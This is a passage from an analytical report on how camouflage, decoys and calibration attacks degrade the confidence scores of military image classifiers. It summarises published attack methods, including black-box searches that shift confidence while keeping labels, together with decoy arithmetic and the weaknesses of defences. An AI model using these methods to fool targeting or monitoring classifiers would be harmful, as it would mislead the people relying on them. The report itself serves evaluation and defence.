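Van der Burg and colleagues also filmed a person in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest for 59 seconds. The detector found the person in the vast majority of frames. In 14 frames chosen to cover a range of scores, its confidence ran from 0.26 to 0.97. Kneeling or hiding partly behind a tree made a large difference. A system that discarded detections below 0.3 and treated those above 0.7 as confident would miss the person in one frame and confidently report them in another, even though the suit was the same. A single score for a type of camouflage means little without the pose,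 distance and background.

### The retraining cycle

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, but Russia could then change the paint, and they would have to retrain it again. The swirling pattern may already be such a change. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but wouldn't discuss specifics. There are no public figures for how long the retraining takes or how much performance it restores.

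Which side gains from the cycle would depend on those figures. If Ukraine needs three weeks to collect pictures and retrain, and Russia repaints its trucks every four weeks, the classifier is out of date three-quarters of the time. Developers may be able to shorten the delay because, as Newdick notes, they can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment. They could render a truck in hundreds of patterns before anyone paints one. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to handle an endless supply of patterns, and cites Moore's warning that programmers could put a lot of time into one pattern for little gain.

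Engineers could also train a classifier to ignore paint and rely on shape, but it would probably mistake more civilian trucks for military ones on roads that both use. De Cubber gives the example of a classifier trained on military buses, which shouldn't label school buses as military. Forest green paint and the "Z" that Russia puts on its vehicles would be obvious cues for telling military vehicles from civilian ones.

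The stripes may solve this problem for Ukraine. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so developers could train drones to look for them, as Newdick points out. After retraining, stripes would raise the classifier's score for a truck instead of lowering it. Russia could then paint stripes on a few worthless trucks as decoys.

### Nets and tarpaulins

Ordinary camouflage may matter more than stripes. Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all still camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Unlike the comments on striped trucks, this is a practitioner's estimate of an effect in combat.

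It is still a single rough figure, given without the number of targets, and "capture" could mean finding a target or locking on to one an operator has already found.

Researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB and the arms maker Rheinmetall tested software on drone pictures of a university campus near Munich, with real nets, tarpaulins and people in uniform placed around it (Strauss, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026, *Multispectral Anomaly Detection*). The software looked for anything that didn't belong in the scene rather than trying to name vehicles. This approach is useful when an army has few labelled pictures of camouflage.

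Single pixels were of little use for finding the hidden objects, because their values fell within the range of the background in visible, near-infrared and thermal images. A classical statistical method performed poorly. A small neural network detected the objects accurately when it had all three types of data together, but its training and test images came from the same collection, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar camouflage net.

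Strauss and colleagues report how many objects the software found and how many of its detections were correct, but not its confidence. The approach could work well against dazzle paint because the software searches for unusual patterns. It is less useful for deciding what to attack, since an anomaly under a tarpaulin could be a launcher or a stack of hay.

### Decoys on the ground and in the air

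A decoy has to attract attention. US doctrine, quoted by Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies, defines a decoy as an imitation intended to deceive "enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". That definition covers classifiers as well as people, but the reports from Ukraine mostly describe decoys meant to deceive human operators or radar.

In November 2026, *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported that Russia was putting mannequins in trenches. According to the report, AI systems "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but this is a possibility, not an observed case.

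Reports of inflatable decoys appeared the same month. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes cheap copies of aircraft, tanks and air defence systems, some of them from China. Udinmwen's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (2026) gives a starting price of a few hundred dollars.

The size of the trade in inflatable decoys is uncertain. 24 Канал's *120 мільйонів на надувні літаки й танки* (2026) cites a Telegraph finding that Russia has imported at least $120 million of Chinese goods since February 2022 under a customs code that makers of inflatables use. The code also covers civilian products, so the figure does not measure spending on decoys.

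Some of the inflatables imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles, according to Internetua's *РФ закупила в Китаї надувних макетів військової техніки на $120 млн* (2026). The article also cites Robert Tollast, a RUSI researcher, as saying that such decoys make Ukraine use up precision munitions. Sandboxx describes earlier Russian inflatables with built-in heat packs to fool infrared cameras at night.

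Ukraine uses decoys too, and Udinmwen reports that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. The decoy worked, but we can't tell from the strike whether a person or a program identified the target.

On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described decoys and camouflage used together. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy of the Kozerog, a mobile launcher, in a Russian position. The brigade says Russian troops place such dummies in view near real weapons, which they hide much better. After the Russians fire, Ukrainian drone operators look for the source and find the dummy first.

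In another case, the Russians made a damaged tank look like the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby. A classifier shown this scene could confidently report the damaged tank as the working one and fail to detect the sheltered tank, with no sign that it had missed anything. The brigade's account is about human operators, though, and they recognised the trick in these cases.

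There is more evidence that decoys work in the air. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed drones that Russia has mixed into its attacks since 2024, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that sends radar waves back towards their source, so a small object produces a large echo. The echo is close enough to that of an armed Shahed drone for air defences to treat the decoy as a threat.

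According to media reports, decoys make up half of the drones in these swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. The effect Maurin documents is therefore on spending, because the decoys use up interceptors.

Maurin proposes aiming deception at the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". In Maurin's own example from the front, a fake radio call fooled people rather than software, drawing Russian soldiers out of a bunker. Maurin expects that a new imitation may succeed when a system first encounters it, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake, but presents neither outcome as certain. The admission that the effect has not been observed is somewhat more credible because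 Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and would benefit from a stronger claim.

### When the picture supports the label

When a drone photographs a good decoy, such as an inflatable tank, the picture looks like a tank even to people. The label "tank" fits the picture, and the mistake is about what the object is made of. With a computed perturbation, an attacker alters a few pixels so that a network labels a truck "tank", though anyone who looks at the picture can still see a truck.

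Suppose an inflatable launcher looks exactly like a real one from the drone's position. Nobody could tell the two apart from that picture alone. If there are $d$ decoys for every real launcher, and each is equally likely to appear in a picture, the correct confidence in "real launcher" is

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

With one decoy per launcher this is 0.5, and with three it is 0.25. Improving the network cannot make it possible to determine $d$ from the picture, because $d$ depends on how many decoys the enemy has set out.

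The classifier may also have no suitable label for a decoy. If its only classes are launcher, tank and truck, it is reasonable for it to label an inflatable launcher "launcher" with 0.95 confidence. Confuser rejection is meant to fix this by having the classifier reject confusers, which are objects that resemble its targets. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* notes that without it, a network's outputs for targets and confusers "look indistinguishable".

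The damaged tank is an even harder case, because "tank" is the right label for it. A tester who checks labels against the type of object would count the answer as correct, and the calibration error wouldn't rise, even though a missile fired at the wreck would be wasted.

### Three decoys for every launcher

Even a classifier that rejects some decoys can produce mostly false reports if there are enough of them. Suppose a system reports "launcher" at 0.95 confidence for 90% of real launchers and 80% of decoys, and makes no other false reports. Among 100 launchers and 300 decoys, it makes 90 correct reports and 240 false ones. The share of its reports that are real is

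$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.9}{3.3} \approx 27\%$$

| Decoys per launcher | Confidence | Share of reports that are real | Reports for each real launcher found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 10% | 9.9 |

A confidence of 0.95 would match the accuracy only if there were about one decoy for every 17 launchers. With three decoys per launcher, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 68 percentage points. An abstention threshold doesn't help, since the decoys score the same as the launchers. At that ratio, for 95% of its reports to be real launchers, a system that reports 90% of the launchers could report only about 1.6% of the decoys.

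The 80% figure is invented, and a real classifier might do much better. But if there were three decoys per launcher and it reported only 20% of the decoys as launchers, 60% of its reports would be of real launchers, still far below the stated 95%.

A commander might reasonably attack even when only 27% of the reported launchers are real, if destroying a launcher is worth more than 3.7 missiles. But a commander who plans by the stated confidence of 0.95 would expect to need about 105 missiles to hit 100 launchers and would need about 370, assuming that every missile hits the object it is aimed at.

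An army that knew the number of decoys could correct the confidence to 0.27, but the correction would hold only until the enemy changed that number. If the enemy inflated another 300 decoys, the share of real launchers among the reports would fall to 16%.

### Telling a decoy from the real thing

A second kind of sensor can help if it measures something the decoy doesn't imitate. Suppose a thermal camera confirms 90% of the real launchers in the earlier example but only 30% of the decoys. That leaves 81 correct reports and 72 false ones, so 53% of the reports are correct instead of 27%. If heat packs raise the confirmation rate for decoys to 80%, the share of correct reports falls back to 30%.

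Decoy makers already design for several sensors. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) describes a project to build a portable decoy of the Bradley armoured vehicle from hardware-store materials. Student teams worked on its appearance, heat and radio signals.

Testing decoys against people doesn't show how well they would work against software, and even the human tests can be hard to interpret. In *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues asked 23 Czech military students to look for six objects on a training range, including a vehicle under a net and two dummy mortars, one made from a plastic tube and the other from logs. The researchers credit the decoys with a "concealment effectiveness" of 70%, which is an odd sign of success because decoys are meant to be noticed.

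Another remedy is to give the classifier a class for decoys. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in effect do this in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. They trained detectors to tell apart metal tanks, plastic tanks, metal missile vehicles, plastic missile vehicles and jeeps. Their drone carries an infrared camera, a camera that separates light into 25 bands, and one that measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Metal and plastic reflect and emit light differently, so a plastic copy with the right shape and colour may still stand out.

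The combined system found 70% of the vehicles, compared with 52% to 62% for detectors using a single sensor. About 90% of its reports were correct. The infrared detector missed a metal tank in one scene, which Wang and colleagues attribute to metal emitting little infrared and reflecting its surroundings. But the vehicles were scale models, and a real tank that has been driving has a hot engine.

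The system accepts a report only if at least two sensors agree on the class and location, or if a single detector's confidence exceeds 0.75. A decoy that fools only one sensor can therefore be accepted if that sensor's detector scores it above 0.75. When sensors agree, the system takes a weighted average of their scores, so two reports at 0.6 combine to 0.6. If the sensors' errors were independent, agreement should normally raise the confidence, so the combined score is not a reliable probability.

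The 90% also depends on the mix of objects in the test, which had about as many pictures of plastic tanks as of metal ones. If 90% of the system's reports of metal tanks were correct in that test, and the rest were all plastic tanks, only about 75% would be correct with three plastic tanks for each metal one. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the system mistook plastic tanks for metal ones, or its confidence when it did.

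## Whether good calibration survives an attack on confidence

Neither the reports from Ukraine nor the tests on model cars measured calibration. Direct comparisons of calibration before and after an attack come from tests in which small digital changes to an image alter the classifier's confidence but not its predicted label. In one of these tests, a network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.052 to 0.606 while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

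### Moving the confidence and keeping the label

*Calibration Attacks*, by Stephen Obadinma and two colleagues, describes four attacks. For a picture that the network assigns to class $k$, the underconfidence attack searches for a small change that minimises

$$p_k - \max_{j \ne k} p_j$$

which is the lead of class $k$ over the runner-up. The overconfidence attack minimises $1 - p_k$. The random attack draws a confidence at random for each picture and moves the score towards it. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones. All four discard any change that would alter the label.

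The main experiments used a black-box search. It alters square areas of the picture at random positions, reads the network's new scores, and keeps the alterations that move the confidence in the intended direction. No pixel can change by more than 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 of 255 levels. The team attacked 500 pictures from each collection, including CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and German traffic signs:

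| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100: average confidence | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100: ECE | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100: ECE | ResNet-50, traffic signs: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.572 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.549 | 0.399 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.419 |

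On CIFAR-100, the strongest attack took about 73 queries per picture against ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The underconfidence attack lowered average confidence to 0.465, so a system that withholds answers with confidence below 0.7 would send many correct labels to an analyst.

The maximum miscalibration attack works only if the attacker knows which of the classifier's answers are wrong. This is less of an obstacle in war than elsewhere, because an army knows which of its own launchers are inflatable. But capturing a drone would not be enough to carry out the attack, because the attacker also has to edit the image file, which requires access to the defender's network.

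### Why lowering confidence raises ECE more

If an attacker raises every confidence to 1, the ECE of a network with accuracy $q$ becomes $1-q$. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 that is 0.119, close to the measured 0.124. If the attacker lowers every confidence to some value $c$ below $q$, the ECE becomes $q-c$, which is 0.38 at $c = 0.5$. An accurate network already gives high confidence to most answers, so an attacker can lower its confidence much further than raise it. The vision transformer was already underconfident, so raising its confidence improved its ECE.

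A small rise in ECE can still be dangerous. After the overconfidence attack, ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.996, which is possible only if at most 4% of its answers scored below 0.9. Since about 12% of its answers are wrong, at least two-thirds of the wrong ones must pass an abstention threshold of 0.9.

The maximum miscalibration attack combines both directions. With $K$ classes, the lowest possible confidence is $1/K$. If every right answer falls to that level and every wrong one rises to 1, the ECE is

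$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

Obadinma and colleagues prove an upper limit on the calibration error that an attack of this kind can cause. The limit is 0.70 for a classifier with three classes and 90% accuracy, and 0.99 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The measured error for ResNet-50 was 0.606, below the limit partly because the team restricted each search to 1,000 rounds.

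Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. The team took images that ResNet-50 classified with about 0.9 confidence and tried to change that confidence by 0.1. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. From a starting confidence of 0.8, the averages were 6.5 queries to lower it and 9.8 to raise it.

They don't explain the difference, but the softmax function probably accounts for part of it. With two classes, a confidence of $p$ requires a logit lead of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the lead by 0.81, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, where the raised scores ended on average, changes the lead by 2.40. Starting from 0.8, the lead changes by 0.54 going down to 0.7 and by 0.81 going up to 0.9, a ratio of 1.5, which is also the ratio of the query counts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on the vision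 transformer needed 20 queries to lower confidence from 0.9 and 884 to raise it. Perhaps random squares more often damage the evidence for a label than add to it.

### Stand-ins, ensembles and detectors

The white-box version did less damage. After the maximum miscalibration attack on ResNet-50, the ECE was 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the black-box version. The team took only ten steps, and because steps that follow the gradient often flip the label, they applied only a small part of each step when lowering confidence. Knowing the network doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since an attacker with a full copy could also use the black-box search.

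Attacks did less damage when they were computed on a different model from the one they targeted. Underconfidence attacks computed on the vision transformer still raised ResNet-50's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.104 with the black-box search and to 0.196 with the white-box one, about two and four times its value without an attack.

The team also averaged the outputs of the two networks and attacked the pair through the transformer. With the white-box attack, the pair's ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048, but this small rise doesn't show a successful defence, because the pair's accuracy fell along with its confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so accuracy must have fallen to between 59% and 69%. It could fall because the attack's search kept the transformer's labels unchanged,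 but not the pair's.

These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, three detectors distinguished pictures altered by the ordinary black-box attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. For the maximum miscalibration attack, the figures were 0.55, 0.72 and 0.89. On traffic signs, however, one detector still reached 0.99 against the white-box version.

### Binoculars ahead of a tank

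Attacks that change a model's confidence but not its accuracy go back to at least 2021, when Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* presented a general method that works on several kinds of uncertainty estimate. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had attacked one family of uncertainty models, but often changed accuracy too.

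In one example, the image classifier EfficientNet labelled a picture of a tank "tank" with high confidence and a picture of binoculars "tank" with low confidence. Small changes to both pictures left the labels the same but gave the binoculars the higher confidence. Any confidence threshold that accepted the real tank would then accept the binoculars too.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones. They didn't measure ECE, which matters less for abstention. Their main metric is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every share of answers the system might accept. For EfficientNet, which is right 77.7% of the time on ImageNet, a white-box attack raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3%.

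This is almost the worst possible result. If a share $e$ of all answers is wrong and every wrong answer outranks every right one, the average is

$$e\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

which is 55.8% for an $e$ of 22.3%. An operator who accepted only the most confident fifth of the answers would get almost nothing but errors.

The changes were tiny, at most 1.3 brightness levels with a mean of 0.65. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so an attacker who has to save the picture would probably need somewhat larger changes. Attackers without access to the network can also do harm. Using ten stand-in networks, queries for the target's labels, and changes of up to about 13 levels, they raised the average to 30%.

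Combining several networks helped mainly against the weakest attacks. At a limit of about an eighth of a brightness level, the average was 27% for a single ResNet-50 and 13% for ten combined. At 1.3 levels, the averages were 56% and 51%. The attack also worked on a network trained to abstain, raising the error rate among the answers it accepted on CIFAR-10 from 0.7% to 8.3%.

The networks in this study are old, and its exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the weakness persists. The 2026 attacks on vision-language models described earlier also made confidence worse than random guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

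### Does a lower benign ECE help?

The results in *Calibration Attacks* include eight undefended networks tested on CIFAR-100 with the strongest black-box attack. Sorted by benign ECE, they show a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss:

| Network | Benign ECE | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Large | 0.026 | 0.461 |
| Swin-Base | 0.034 | 0.464 |
| Swin-Small | 0.036 | 0.511 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.037 | 0.531 |
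| ViT-large | 0.037 | 0.531 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.051 | 0.539 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| ViT-base | 0.064 | 0.616 |

Networks with better benign calibration were also better calibrated under attack (correlation 0.91), which is evidence that benign calibration is at least somewhat informative about calibration under attack. However, this result comes from only eight networks on one collection of images, and with the white-box attack the correlation across nine networks was about 0.45. The benefit was also small, as the best-calibrated network still had an ECE of 0.461 under attack, about 18 times its benign ECE.

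A buyer would also want to know whether improving a network's calibration makes it more resistant, and here the evidence is mostly negative. Obadinma and colleagues applied various treatments to ResNet-50 and repeated the maximum miscalibration attack:

| Treatment | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: ECE before / after | Traffic signs: ECE before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.052 / 0.606 | 0.019 / 0.419 |
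| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 / 0.643 | 0.019 / 0.396 |
| Splines | 88% | 0.020 / 0.681 | 0.018 / 0.129 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 / 0.431 | 0.017 / 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84% | 0.048 / 0.504 | 0.020 / 0.324 |
| Misleading the attacker's search | 88% | 0.038 / 0.225 | 0.023 / 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 / 0.218 | 0.019 / 0.097 |

The spline method fits a smooth curve that converts each confidence into a better calibrated one. On CIFAR-100, it gave the best ECE before the attack and the worst after it. On traffic signs, the figures before the attack all lie between 0.017 and 0.023, while those after it range from 0.071 to 0.419, so a buyer who saw only the earlier figures could not have picked the resistant version.

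Dang and colleagues found something similar in graph networks, which classify the points in a network of links, such as bank accounts joined by transactions. Their white-box attacks added or removed links and lowered confidence. On a collection of medical papers linked by citations, temperature scaling and a method that reweights the links both gave an ECE of 0.055 before the attack. After the attack, the ECE was 0.135 with temperature scaling and 0.065 with the reweighted links. With a third method, matrix scaling, it rose from 0.010 to 0.135.

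(The paper also has a theorem that raising confidence increases the calibration error more for accurate networks. It can't be right as stated. For a network with ten classes that is always right, the formula gives an error of 0.9, but full confidence in answers that are always right is perfect calibration.)

### Defences that repair only the ECE

The two most successful treatments in the ResNet-50 table have weaknesses that ECE doesn't measure. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, moves all confidences into a narrow range near the top of the scale, usually the highest three or four of 15 equal bins. With three bins, every answer has a confidence of at least 0.8. These confidences are close to the network's 88% accuracy, so the ECE stays low. But a system that withholds answers with confidence below 0.7 would withhold nothing.

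In the extreme case, a network that reported 0.88 for every picture would keep an ECE of zero under any attack that did not change its labels, but its scores would be as useless as those of the recogniser that always outputs 0.5. The team suggests that operators could instead reject a fixed share of answers, starting with the lowest scores. This works only if most wrong answers still have the lowest scores after the attack, and the maximum miscalibration attack is designed to give them the highest.

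The other successful treatment slightly changes the network's outputs to send an attacker who searches by query in the wrong direction. It resembles the badly scaled film-review classifier described earlier, which resisted an attack only until the attackers rescaled its logits. An enemy with a captured copy might read the scores before the system alters them, and the black-box test doesn't cover that case.

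### The separate effect of robust training

In the ResNet-50 table, temperature scaling and adversarial training gave almost the same benign ECE on CIFAR-100, 0.034 and 0.035, but after the attack ECE rose to 0.643 and 0.431 respectively. Benign calibration can't explain that difference, so adversarial training is the likely explanation. However, it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, and an ECE of 0.431 is still very poor.

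Stronger robust training reduced the effect of the attack further, but made the network less accurate and less well calibrated even without an attack. Obadinma and colleagues tested three networks from a public ranking of robust models. On CIFAR-100, the networks had an accuracy of 62% to 69%, and their ECE rose from between 0.137 and 0.190 on ordinary pictures to between 0.209 and 0.248 under attack. An army using such a network would accept many more ordinary mistakes in return for confidence scores that an attacker can't change as much.

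*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of robust and ordinary networks. It covers 71 adversarially trained networks and ordinary versions of the same designs. The robust networks were less confident in their wrong answers, even on unaltered pictures. Under a white-box attack, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right.

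Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers, so a network can be less overconfident without being well calibrated. A network that is right 90% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 has a fairly low overconfidence of 0.6, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3. They found that robust networks were not always better calibrated on unaltered pictures. Under attacks of a kind not used in training, confidence was about as poor a guide to errors in robust networks as in ordinary ones.

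The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training either. Some of the robust networks had learned from extra data that none of the ordinary versions used. Network design also affected confidence, since two unusual designs had low confidence with or without adversarial training.

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared how well a single network was calibrated on different pictures. For each unaltered test picture, they measured how large a change an attack needed to alter the network's label, then sorted the pictures by that size into ten equal groups. The pictures that were easiest to attack generally had the worst calibration, and the hardest had an expected calibration error close to zero. On ImageNet, however, the easiest group was relatively well calibrated.

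This gives a tester a hint about where to look for benign errors, but it doesn't show that fixing those errors would protect the network. Qin and colleagues trained networks to be less certain about easily attacked pictures, which improved calibration, including on data that differed from the training set. But a picture close to the boundary between "tank" and "truck" can stay just as close after the network's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

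Adversarial training doesn't reliably preserve the order of the confidence scores either. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an adversarially trained EfficientNet and saw no significant gain overall, though their figures show one for smaller changes to the image. With changes of about an eighth of a brightness level, the average error rate among accepted answers was 14%, compared with 29% for the ordinary version. With changes ten times that size, the rate was 57% for the adversarially trained version and 55% for the ordinary one. They suggest that adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to flip a label, and that training on smaller ones might work better.

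As described earlier, the 2025 retraining of CLIP also steadied confidence under attack at a cost in ordinary accuracy.

### What a test of one system would have to report

None of these studies measured calibration on netted vehicles or inflatable decoys. To find out whether a particular military classifier stays calibrated under deception, a tester would have to run it on deceptive images and compute the same figures as for benign ones. The tester would need to report results separately for decoys, nets, printed patterns and digital changes, because an average over all four could hide a complete failure on one.

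Each row should also state what the attacker knew. A camouflage net hung by soldiers who have never seen the system is a much weaker test than the best of 50 nets tried on a captured copy. Three levels would cover most cases: no access, a stand-in network, and a full copy with its confidence scores. For digital changes, the report should give the largest change permitted and the number of queries.

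ECE alone would not be enough for any row. The tester would need to report accuracy as well, since the pair of averaged networks kept a low ECE while its accuracy collapsed. The direction of the calibration error also matters, because underconfidence gives analysts too much to review, while overconfidence lets errors escape their review. The share of wrong answers above the abstention threshold would reveal the weakness of a defence like compression scaling. For a detector, the tester would also have to count the real vehicles it missed, and for decoys, report the number per real target.

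Four kinds of deception at three levels of knowledge make 12 rows, so Lane's minimum of 500 labelled samples per row would require 6,000 pictures containing a deception. Five hundred photographs of one camouflage net from nearly the same angle would not count as 500 independent samples, so the tester would also need many vehicles, backgrounds and distances. The tester would have to repeat the attacks after any retraining or change of threshold, because an attacker would aim at the new version.
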